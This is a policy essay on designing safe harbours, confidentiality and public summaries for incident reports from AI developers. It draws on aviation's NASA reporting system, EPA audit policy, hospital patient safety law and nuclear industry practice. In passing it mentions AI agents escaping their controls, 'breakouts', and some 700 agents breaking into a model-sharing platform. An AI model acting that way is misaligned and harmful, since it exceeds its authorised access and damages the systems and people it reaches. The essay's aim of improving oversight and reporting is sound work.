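The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has the best-known safe harbour. It bans the use of reports as evidence and waives penalties.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting a mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. A second radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and Accascina thought the controller had given permission to enter restricted airspace, when the instruction was to stay out. The plane clipped a corner of the area, and nothing else happened.

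Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA first checks the reports for crimes and accidents. It passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with a copy to the FAA and the names still attached. It removes details that would identify the people involved from every other report. It date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, keeping no copy. The FAA may not use these reports, or information derived from them, to penalise anyone, unless they concern a crime or an accident.

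The FAA may still hear of the violation from somebody else, such as the controller who watched Accascina's plane on radar. In that case it can investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it imposes no fine and suspends no licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
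- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known of it.

If a pilot breaks a rule on purpose and reports it, the FAA can't use the report, but it can still punish the pilot using other evidence because the waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations. A pilot who has benefited from the waiver has a violation on record and can't get a second waiver within five years.

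Limiting a waiver to "inadvertent" violations has caused trouble. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction Not as Easy* describes a case in which the transportation board upheld a finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver didn't apply. AI developers would often be in the same position. Suppose the prescription company released an update knowing that about one renewal in 100,000 would contain an error. It didn't intend any particular error, but it expected some. A waiver should depend on something easier to establish, such as whether the company knew of the specific fault and left it in place.

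The exclusion of accidents matters even more. The aviation system does not offer secrecy or leniency once a plane crashes or somebody is badly hurt. An AI reporting condition mostly covers incidents that have already harmed someone, so the aviation record is better evidence about how to get near misses reported than how to get companies to admit injuries.

The penalty waiver also has value only because somebody else might reveal the violation. NASA never tells the FAA who filed, so a pilot whom nobody saw faces no penalty and needs no waiver. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, objected that air traffic controllers can see what is happening without a report, while a body overseeing AI depends on what companies volunteer. A company that is sure nobody else will notice a fault gains nothing from a waived fine, so it needs another reason to report, such as a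 duty to do so and a real chance that the agency will find out if it doesn't.

### Report numbers when protection came and went

Advocates of safe harbours often cite how aviation reporting changed when regulators granted or withdrew protection. The figures mostly support them, but in each case something else changed too.

The FAA first tried immunity with near mid-air collisions. From 1 January 1968 to 31 December 1971, it did not penalise pilots who reported them. *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (FAA, 1972) announced the end of this policy, but the FAA still asked for reports and said it would respond with corrective action, not discipline. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) relays congressional testimony from 1979 that the number of reports then fell dramatically, until the FAA abandoned the scheme because it no longer produced useful results.

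This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Eisenbraun gives no counts, and the article says the FAA revoked immunity after about a year, although the policy lasted four years. The witnesses spoke for pilots, controllers and business aircraft owners, who were trying to save a similar immunity at the time. The FAA gave a different reason for ending the immunity. According to its official chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), later data had confirmed the findings of a study based on the 1968 reports, so the agency saw no need to continue the immunity.

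The FAA's later counts suggest that any from 1968 to 1972 would have to be read carefully. After most of the country's air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981 and lost their jobs, the FAA cited a falling number of near misses as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group then obtained the original field reports and found that many had never reached the database. According to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, the FAA raised its 1983 total from 286 to 475 and its 1984 total from 299 to 589. Almost half of the 1984 reports had been left out of the original total because of clerical practice alone, without any change in what pilots feared from reporting.

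Immunity also didn't ensure that reports came from the most dangerous places. The FAA concluded from the 1968 reports that most hazardous near misses happened in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control. The transportation board studied that year's 38 collisions, which killed 71 people, and found that most happened in uncrowded airspace at or near airports without air traffic control.

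In May 1975 the FAA tried again, offering immunity for reports of all kinds of hazard. The immunity did not cover accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme because they did not trust the FAA, and it achieved little. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year and received 1,464 in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The system's designers had expected about 2,000 a year, but by 1979 it was receiving more than 5,000. Immunity had been available before NASA took over, so it can't explain the increase by itself. The change of recipient probably mattered, and so did the pilots' and controllers' organisations, which now urged their members to take part.

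In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the penalty waiver while keeping reports anonymous. After protests and a congressional hearing, he narrowed the waiver instead. Until then, one report had protected everyone involved in an incident. From July 1979 it protected only the person who filed it, and only if that person had no earlier violation on record. Reporting did not collapse after the change, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* puts the later volume at about 32,000 reports a year, most of them from pilots. Some of the growth came with rising air traffic, and the new rule may have increased the count because each person in a cockpit now had a reason to file a separate report on the same event. Still, the long growth after 1979 suggests that a limited waiver can be enough to keep people reporting.

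In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports that airlines had filed. Operators complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level (Civil Aviation Administration of Denmark, 2007). The authority's powers to punish had not changed, so publicity alone seems to have been enough to deter people from reporting.

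The Danish parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes the result. Reports of flight occurrences, which had mostly come from pilots, rose by more than 75 percent over the first two years. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports. About a quarter concerned air traffic control, and many of these described types of events that nobody had reported before. The reports revealed many cases in which a plane or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway in use, and the authority and service providers acted on them.

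But the law made reporting compulsory and the reports confidential at the same time as it barred prosecution on the basis of a report. It also made a breach of confidentiality an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. The totals therefore don't show how much of the rise came from the ban on prosecution. If the 75 percent increase was measured from the low level of 1998, it brought reports back to only about 88 percent of the 1996 level. And the law covered occurrences that had not become accidents or formal incidents, so it too provides little evidence about whether people will admit serious harm.

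The Danish case is encouraging for an AI agency because it combined protection with a duty to report, as a waiver would. It does not show that protection would work without the duty.

### A safe harbour for companies

Pilots report their own mistakes to protect their own licences. A company has more to consider, including a waiver that may be worth $100 million, and it has lawyers to advise it and some control over who else finds out. Most pilots can go five years without a violation, but a company that renews prescriptions for a million patients probably can't. If the agency copied the five-year condition, it would protect the company's first report but few of the later ones.

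Aviation has a separate route for companies, which disclose violations directly to the FAA. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that if the FAA decides a violation calls a company's basic qualification into question, it can refuse leniency and shut the business down, even though the company has confessed and followed the disclosure instructions. An AI agency should keep its power to suspend a dangerous system separate from its decisions about fines, or developers will expect the agency to use that power against anyone who reports something serious.

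The longest record of a safe harbour for companies comes from pollution control. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000 under the title *Incentives for Self-Policing*. A company that qualifies pays none of the punitive part of its fine. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, so that it gains no advantage over competitors that obeyed. The agency also generally does not recommend criminal charges against the company, though it makes no such promise to individual managers.

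Full relief depends on nine conditions:

- The company found the violation through an audit or a system for checking its own compliance.
- It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It disclosed the violation in writing within 21 days of discovery.
- It did so before the government or a private plaintiff would probably have found the violation.
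- It corrected the violation within 60 days and repaired any harm.
- It agreed to prevent a recurrence.
- The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at the site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern at the company's sites in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and did not breach an existing order or agreement.
- The company cooperated with the EPA.

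A company that meets all of these except the first gets a 75 percent reduction.

Some of these conditions would defeat the purpose of an AI waiver if they were copied into it. The waiver requires the prescription company to monitor its system, so any incident found through that monitoring would fail the second condition. The patient's two nights in hospital might count as serious harm. An agency could also treat almost any failure as a breach of the waiver agreement. The policy's requirements to disclose quickly, repair the fault and prevent a recurrence would work much better in a waiver.

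In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to use the policy to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement measures against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Part of the link with inspections may arise because inspectors tend to visit sites with problems, which have more to disclose. But the finding fits the insurance motive in aviation, since a company has more reason to seek protection from a fine when it expects regulators to look for violations.

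In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had shifted their attention away from these facilities, and the improvement suggests that the facilities deserved the lighter treatment and weren't disclosing just to keep inspectors away. The disclosure may not have caused the improvement, however, since a facility whose new manager had already decided to clean up might both disclose and improve.

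An earlier study by Short and Toffel, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), makes the lighter treatment look riskier. It followed facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and found that they were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep those promises. An AI agency could reasonably reward a developer that reports well with fewer routine checks, but it shouldn't stop checking, especially if the developer has broken earlier promises.

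In earlier theoretical work, Pfaff and Sanchirico doubted that firms would volunteer their worst violations. Their *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared violations disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Firms may have held back serious cases, or they may just commit more paperwork violations than other kinds. Either way, an AI agency that judged its safe harbour by the number of reports could consider it a success even if most of the reports were trivial.

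### Deterrence and compensation

Bond argued that the aviation waiver should be abolished because it let people escape punishment for violations committed "in full public view". In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had to abandon another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the waiver's immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond called this abuse, though a safety researcher might have welcomed the extra reports.

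His opponents disputed the damage. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee, replied that about 28 percent of the abandoned cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. He found deficiencies in the FAA's own equipment or procedures in another 40 percent. NASA's staff also checked about 3,300 of the FAA's requests from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. The waiver had not applied in 21 of those, but FAA officials seem to have dropped them anyway. The waiver may have weakened enforcement less than Bond believed, but these replies don't rule out an effect on how carefully pilots flew.

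Defenders of safe harbours reply that unreported violations go unpunished anyway. How far this is true depends on how likely the agency is to discover them by itself. Suppose a company makes 100 errors that each carry a $1 million fine, and the agency would discover 20 of them by itself. If the company would report all 100 with immunity and none without it, immunity costs the government the $20 million in fines it would have collected, and the agency learns of 80 errors it would have missed. If the company must also spend at least $200,000 on repairs and compensation for each reported error, it has at least as much financial reason to prevent errors as it would without immunity. But if the agency would have discovered 90 of the errors by itself, the government gives up $90 million in fines to learn about ten more.

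The EPA gives no credit for disclosing something that the authorities were about to find. The FAA waives the penalty even if it heard of the violation first, provided the pilot filed within ten days. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face made the breach public. If investigators could soon have traced the attack, the EPA's rule would deny OpenAI credit for coming forward, while the FAA's rule might allow it.

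For a waiver, the FAA's approach to timing seems better. A developer often can't know whether a hospital or customer has already called the agency, and it has less reason to report if it might lose its protection by reporting second. With a 72-hour deadline, the agency forgives few penalties it would otherwise have collected.

A safe harbour that stops patients from suing is harder to justify than one that waives fines. The government can fairly give up a fine because the money would go to the government, but damages belong to the person who was hurt. Victims object that they would lose compensation so that companies will report. The usual reply is that a patient can't sue over an error nobody reveals, which is true of many software errors. That is a reason for the agency to make the company tell the patient, but it doesn't justify taking away the patient's claim once the company has done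 so.

A legislature that wanted to protect reports further could bar their use as evidence in private lawsuits but still let plaintiffs prove the underlying facts with other evidence. The patient's lawyer could then obtain the system's logs and question the engineer, but could not read the company's report to a jury. This would protect the company's frank analysis of what went wrong without hiding the error. It would work only if the logs still existed, and GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve.

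### Wording and testing the safe harbour

The protections could fit into one clause of the prescription waiver:

> If the developer reports an event on time, the agency shall not fine the developer for the event or the conduct that led to it. The agency shall not use the report, or evidence it found only through the report, in any other penalty case against the developer. These protections apply even if someone else reports the event first. They do not apply if the developer knew of the fault and left it in place without telling the agency, or if the developer hid or falsified information about the event. The developer shall repair the fault, tell anyone injured what happened, and offer them compensation. This clause does not limit any person's right to sue, the powers of any other authority, or the agency's power to suspend a dangerous system.

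The clause forgives more than the EPA does, because it covers incidents that caused serious harm, which are the most important ones to have reported. It still forgives less than the broad state immunities for environmental audits that Guerrero and Innes linked to more pollution, because the company has to pay for repairs and compensation. In the earlier example with q at 0.05, the company could pay up to about $12 million of these costs and still gain by reporting.

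The exception for known faults gives the company a reason to tell the agency about a weakness before it hurts anyone. It could also tempt managers to avoid learning about faults, which is another reason to tie the waiver to a fixed level of monitoring.

GovAI recommends trialling safe harbours alongside mandatory near-miss reports, independent investigations of serious events, and corrective plans that officials follow up. The combination makes sense because a safe harbour gives a developer little reason to report something nobody would otherwise find. But an agency that introduced all these measures at once could not tell which had worked, as in Denmark's experiment.

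A trial could begin with the duty to report and add the safe harbour six months later, or offer the safe harbour first for one kind of event, such as failed allergy checks. With only a dozen developers, neither comparison would yield a precise estimate of its effect. The agency could still check whether developers began to disclose faults that an outsider could not have noticed, or only reported more paperwork errors.

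The agency would also have to promise at the outset that reports filed during the trial will stay protected after it ends. When the FAA offered immunity again in 1975, many in aviation remembered the near mid-air collision study and believed the agency had manipulated or left out data they had given it. A developer deciding whether to report in the last month of a trial will want to know how the agency may use the report afterward.

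## Decide who receives reports and who may read them

The safe harbour limits what one agency may do with a report, but it doesn't stop a newspaper from printing the report or a rival from showing it to customers. Either could cost the prescription company more than a fine. In Denmark, publicity alone seems to have halved the number of aviation reports. So the company will want to know who receives its report and who else may read it.

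### Four possible recipients

A developer could report to the agency that granted the waiver, another government body, an independent organisation, or a group run by its industry.

| Recipient | Candour | Enforcement | Learning by other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency that grants the relief | Weakest, because the reader can end the waiver | Strongest, because the agency can check the condition and suspend the system | Only what the agency chooses to publish |
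| A separate government body | Better, if it can't punish and doesn't pass on names | Weak, unless it tells the agency about dangerous faults | Good, if it has staff to analyse reports |
| An independent third party | Good, if the law protects what it receives | None of its own | Good among the companies that use it |
| An industry group | Good among members who trust one another | Peer pressure | Fast for members, slow or absent for everyone else |

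*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine reporting systems in other industries and treats who receives reports as a separate design choice. In American aviation, reports go to NASA, which is separate from the regulator. Sending reports to a body with no power over the waiver should lower q, the chance that a report ends the waiver. In the earlier example, lowering q was enough to change the decision from hiding an incident to reporting it.

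But the agency has suspended a safety rule, and it needs to know if the allergy check is failing. A receipt like the one NASA gives pilots could prove that the company filed on time, but the agency couldn't use it to decide whether to stop the system. So the agency has to receive the required reports itself, and only the voluntary ones can go elsewhere.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary federal hub for AI incidents, inspired partly by NASA's system. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, which routes a single report to every developer and database that the flaw affects, though the demonstration version did not yet deliver to all of them. This matters because several products may share the same flaw. Neither the hub nor FLARE-AI could make a developer file a report or repair a fault.

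### How hospitals report to patient safety organisations

American hospitals can report errors to independent recipients under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose. The hospital describes the error in a protected internal system and sends the description to a patient safety organisation, a public or private body listed by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The organisation pools reports from many hospitals, looks for common causes and sends back advice.

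Congress made this material privileged, so parties to a civil lawsuit can't force the hospital to hand it over. The privilege covers what the hospital prepares for the organisation and reports to it, what the organisation produces, and the hospital's own analysis inside the protected system. It applies as soon as the hospital puts the material in that system, so the hospital doesn't have to rush everything to the organisation to protect it.

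The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, the bill or any other original record. Witnesses can still testify about what they saw. It also doesn't cover records that the hospital must keep or file under another law, which is a large exception. HHS's guidance *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016) counted 26 states and the District of Columbia with their own systems for reporting medical harm in 2014.

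HHS had also found that some hospitals appeared to be abusing the privilege. They kept legally required records only in the protected system and then refused to show them to regulators. Others put a copy in the protected system, destroyed the original and claimed that the copy was privileged. The guidance says that neither practice makes the records privileged, and advises hospitals to keep two separate systems.

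### When the law also requires the report

Courts have disagreed about how far a legal duty to keep a record removes the privilege. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". In 2017, in a malpractice case against Southern Baptist Hospital, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that the federal privilege did not override that right. As quoted in Katten's *Florida Supreme Court Rules That Hospital Adverse Medical Incidents*, the court reasoned that the reports fell outside the privilege, whatever system the hospital stored them in, because state law required hospitals to create and keep them.

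Later decisions were more favourable to hospitals. In 2022 a lower Florida court, the First District Court of Appeal, upheld the privilege over the same constitutional right in *Tallahassee Memorial v Wiles*. In 2024 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, ruled for a hospital group in *In re BayCare Medical Group*. BayCare had dismissed a surgeon, Tara Loux, after surgical errors. Loux sued for discrimination and asked for BayCare's files on other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to produce the files because it also used them for purposes other than reporting to a patient safety organisation.

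The Eleventh Circuit found no such "sole purpose" test in the Act and told the judge to reconsider. Two facts helped BayCare: it had written its mandatory reports to Florida separately, in the state's own portal, and it had never used the protected files to meet an outside duty. The court distinguished the 2017 case because Loux, unlike the patient in that case, claimed no right under state law to see the files. It also noted that Loux could still question the people who made the decisions, since the privilege covers certain documents and not the fact that an error happened.

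These cases concern what hospitals can keep secret, and don't show whether the privilege made them more candid. They also point to a problem in drafting an AI waiver. The prescription company must report harm to a patient to keep its waiver, so a law modelled on the 2005 Act probably wouldn't protect its report. Its lawyer would then advise it to file a bare notice that the software had harmed somebody, and to explain why in a protected file that the agency can't demand.

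The law creating the waiver should therefore explicitly protect part of the required report. The company could fill in a form stating when the event happened, whom it affected, which safeguard failed and where the logs are. Courts and other authorities could obtain these facts in the usual way. The company would also have to send the agency its analysis of the cause, and the law would keep that document out of private lawsuits. The legislature has to create this privilege because an agency can't do so in a contract.

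A form with fixed fields would also make it easier to tell what belongs in each document. HHS observes that hospitals can readily separate required from voluntary material when a rule specifies the data it requires, but struggle when the rule is vague. The agreement should say that moving a log into a protected file doesn't remove the company's duty to produce it. Otherwise, AI developers will use protected files to withhold required records, as hospitals have done.

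### What the nuclear industry tells itself

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time and nobody was hurt. The same type of failure occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania eighteen months later. The operators there, who had received no adequate warning about the Ohio event, made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

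American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. INPO circulates lessons from events at members' plants. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives see one another's, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. A poor grade can therefore embarrass a company and raise its premiums without being made public.

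Joseph Rees, in the 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, explains that members were willing to submit to this because another accident at any plant could have closed reactors everywhere. AI developers share some of that risk, since the Hugging Face breach brought calls to regulate all of them. But most nuclear companies in INPO's early years sold electricity in protected territories, so one had little to gain from another's embarrassment. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a rival may also learn what a model can do from a candid account of how it escaped its controls.

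INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Rees describes how INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting them to change enough. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had slept on duty, and INPO's criticism then had far more influence. The government did not rely on INPO to hear about failures, because plants must report specified events to the NRC, which publishes the reports. The industry's confidential channel adds to a public one, which is a reason to doubt that a confidential channel alone would be enough for AI.

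### SAFE, the proposed AI exchange

The closest AI counterpart is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, proposed in August 2026. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors to the draft. SAFE would collect incidents and near misses in confidence, warn affected organisations, and turn repeated failures into tests and guidance. The draft calls for independent governance so that no one company or part of the industry controls the findings. SAFE is still a proposal, and the coalition's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as a current request for comments.

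The draft is stricter than one might expect from a voluntary group. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have four business days to send SAFE a confidential report. The public would get an initial account of the facts within 30 days, where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. Members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions and the permissions it held. A member couldn't avoid the duty by saying that it or its agent had believed the environment was simulated.

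But SAFE has no formal safe harbour. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of security companies, which already share information about attackers, but it is not yet known whether members would admit that their own agent was the attacker. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent when the alliance launched in July. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, SAFE would have missed several of that year's best-known breakouts unless a victim reported them.

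Government agencies could take part in SAFE only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, the pilot whose CircleID piece compared SAFE with NASA's system, objects that the draft gives no role to an international public institution. Companies close to the leading AI markets would decide what counts as an incident, and the categories would be hard to change after a trial phase.

An agency could accept membership in SAFE as one way for a developer to share near misses. But the agency should still require its own report, because it couldn't be sure of seeing one filed with SAFE.

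### Removing names when there are few developers

De-identification means removing anything from a report that would show who filed it or whom it concerns. It works in aviation because NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, and a report of a misheard radio call could come from almost any pilot. But a sandbox may have only a dozen participants. If two of them renew prescriptions, someone who reads a bulletin about a failed allergy check has an even chance of guessing the company, and a pharmacist who uses one of the two products may know for certain.

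A few details in a bulletin can reveal which company it describes. Suppose the company is one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. If one detail fits a third of them and another, unrelated detail fits half, on average only one company fits both. Removing both details may protect that company but leave engineers at other companies with nothing to act on. Some incidents are too distinctive for any editing to disguise, such as 700 agents breaking into a platform for sharing AI models.

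The agency can make a report's source harder to identify by holding reports for several months, combining similar ones and describing the failed safeguard instead of the event. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate reports so that they don't suffer for finding problems. Before publishing a bulletin, the agency could ask a few outside engineers to guess the source, and rewrite the bulletin if they are right more often than chance would predict. This might work for a near miss that several companies could have had, but it usually won't for a serious incident, and the agency shouldn't promise anonymity that a competitor can quickly undo.

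Vague bulletins may also lead readers to suspect the wrong company. A developer with no incident to report could lose a contract because of another company's incident.

### What current laws keep confidential

California exempts the incident reports it receives under SB 53 from its public-records law. Its emergency services office can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information. SB 53 covers so few events that the office might receive one report or none in a year. If it receives only one, it will have no others to combine it with and will have to either expose the company or say very little.

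The European sandboxes already separate private from public documents. An authority may publish the report on a participant's time in the sandbox only if the participant agrees, but it must publish an annual report, or an abstract of one, covering incidents and lessons. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements. They criticise some American state laws for restricting what states may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, arguing that a finding about a deceptive model is much less useful if it stays in a state agency in Illinois.

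An American federal agency also has to consider the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request its records. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports submitted voluntarily, and gave voluntary submissions more protection than required ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court took a broader view of confidential business information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, holding that an agency may withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and provides under an assurance of privacy. A waiver should therefore contain that assurance, though a court might not regard every account of an injured patient as commercial. An exemption from disclosure written by the legislature, as in California, would be safer.

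The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers such an exemption for information about cyber threats and bars regulators from using what companies share to penalise lawful activities. The Act would cover technical details of an attack by an AI agent, but not the wrong prescription, which involved no attack.

The Act's future is uncertain. Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reported on 8 December that a bipartisan House spending bill would extend the Act, which was due to expire three days later. The Act has lapsed a handful of times in two years, despite the Trump administration's calls for a multi-year renewal. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wanted any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. Paul is leaving that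 post, which may remove this obstacle to a long-term renewal.

An AI law should copy the Act's clause that keeps information protected after the Act expires, provided companies shared it while the Act was in force. A company can therefore rely on the protection for what it sends today, but it may still hesitate to build a reporting programme on a law that Congress renews a few months at a time.

### The public's case against secrecy

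From the late 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let makers of some medical devices send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. This regulatory relief was meant to spare companies and officials paperwork about risks they already understood. The FDA kept the summaries out of the public database that doctors and researchers used to check a device's record.

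Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden files since 2016. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who looked up staplers would have seen less than 1 percent of that year's reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old data. A newer programme still lets manufacturers summarise some malfunctions, but the FDA publishes the summaries.

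The manufacturers had reported these events to the FDA. An agency can have a high capture rate, the share of all reportable events that reach it, and still leave the people at risk uninformed. The numbers would have been useful to a surgeon choosing between two staplers, though they don't prove that publication would have prevented particular injuries. Many of the malfunctions may have been harmless, and surgeons had other sources of information.

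Patients have an even stronger claim under an AI waiver, because the government has removed a protection they would otherwise have had. They can't judge whether that was wise if only the company and the agency see the results. Secrecy also protects the agency. Officials who granted a waiver and then ignored ten reports about the same fault would have their own reasons to keep those reports secret.

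Outsiders can help with the analysis too. Arnold and Llerena observe that academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach once it was public. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that companies hold most of the information on how AI systems perform after release, and that policymakers and the public cannot get access to it. The White House did little to change this in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the White House framework for the most powerful models contained no process for public incident reports, and officials had shown companies the final text without letting them photograph it.

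### A confidential report and a public summary

The agency can protect the company's analysis without keeping the event secret. A clause in the prescription waiver could read:

> The developer shall send its full report to the agency, which shall keep it confidential and share it only with people who need it to prevent harm and who accept the same limits. Within 30 days of receiving a report of an injury, or of an action that reached outside systems, the agency shall publish a summary that names the product and states what happened, who may be affected and what the developer has done. At least once a year, the agency shall publish the lessons from all other reports without naming the developers. The developer may correct errors in a summary but may not block it. The agency may withhold details that would identify a patient or employee, reveal a trade secret or expose an unrepaired weakness,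 if it records why and sets a date to review the decision. The agency may warn people at risk at any time.

Accascina proposes similar limits for SAFE. Reports would stay confidential, lessons would be public, and exceptions would be narrow, reviewed, and temporary. The company whose system failed could point out a risk in publishing, but it wouldn't make the final decision.

Naming the product will make some companies less willing to report. In the earlier example at q = 0.05, reporting an incident was about $12 million cheaper than hiding it, so reporting remains cheaper only if the bad publicity, repairs and compensation together cost less than that. For a developer whose waiver is worth much less, the prospect of a named summary could be enough to make it hide the incident. In such a case, the agency might withhold the name until the company has repaired the fault, but not if patients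 need it to protect themselves.

The yearly publication should give totals for each type of failure alongside the amount of use, such as 40 failed allergy checks in two million renewals. Totals alone would make the most-used product look the most dangerous. Journalists may still rank companies by their named incidents, but the agency can decline to rank them itself and can explain how differences in monitoring affect the numbers.

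Publication may also make hiding incidents more expensive. The hospital that blamed an old allergy might read a summary about the same software, recheck its records and find two more patients. If such summaries raised the chance of discovering a hidden incident from 20% to 25%, the expected cost of hiding one would rise by about $5 million, partly offsetting the embarrassment of having reported the first.

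## Protect the employees who notice failures

The clauses drafted so far protect the prescription company or the public, but not the engineer who read the logs, even though the company can report only what its staff tell it.

Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year and sees a one-in-ten chance that raising the error will cost a year's pay, through a lost job or a missed promotion. Staying silent carries perhaps a one-in-fifty chance of the same loss, because somebody may later learn that the engineer knew. The engineer's expected loss is therefore $30,000 from speaking up and $6,000 from staying silent. At q = 0.05, reporting the incident costs the company about $12 million less than hiding it. The company would do well to pay the engineer the $24,000 difference, but nobody has offered, so the engineer says nothing.

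The waiver can make this worse. A company with a waiver has more to lose from reporting a failure, so the engineer who notices one brings worse news to colleagues whose jobs and shares may depend on the product. The company also risks more by hiding the failure, which gives the board a reason to want bad news early. But the engineer answers to a team leader rather than the board, and the team leader's bonus may depend on the waiver being renewed.

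The 72-hour deadline adds to the pressure because it starts when the engineer discovers the failure. An engineer who hesitates for four days has made the company miss it, and may then expect blame for the delay as well as the error.

### Hospital units that recorded more errors

In a 1996 study of drug errors in hospitals, the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found that well-led units recorded more errors, though she had expected them to make fewer.

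Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the paper, reports that investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential reports from staff. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, and tended to be higher in units where staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

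Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the well-led units were more willing to reveal errors. The strongest support is that the manager's coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance, with errors that also showed up in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking largely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described feeling "on trial" in front of the nurse manager. Drug harm that involved no human error was unrelated to leadership, which makes it less likely that the well-led units had more vulnerable patients.

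Eight units is a very small sample, and one did not fit the pattern. The survey's measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at only 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that the study could not separate the errors people made from those investigators detected. The study therefore cannot show whether the open units were safer, only that a low error count may come from frightened staff.

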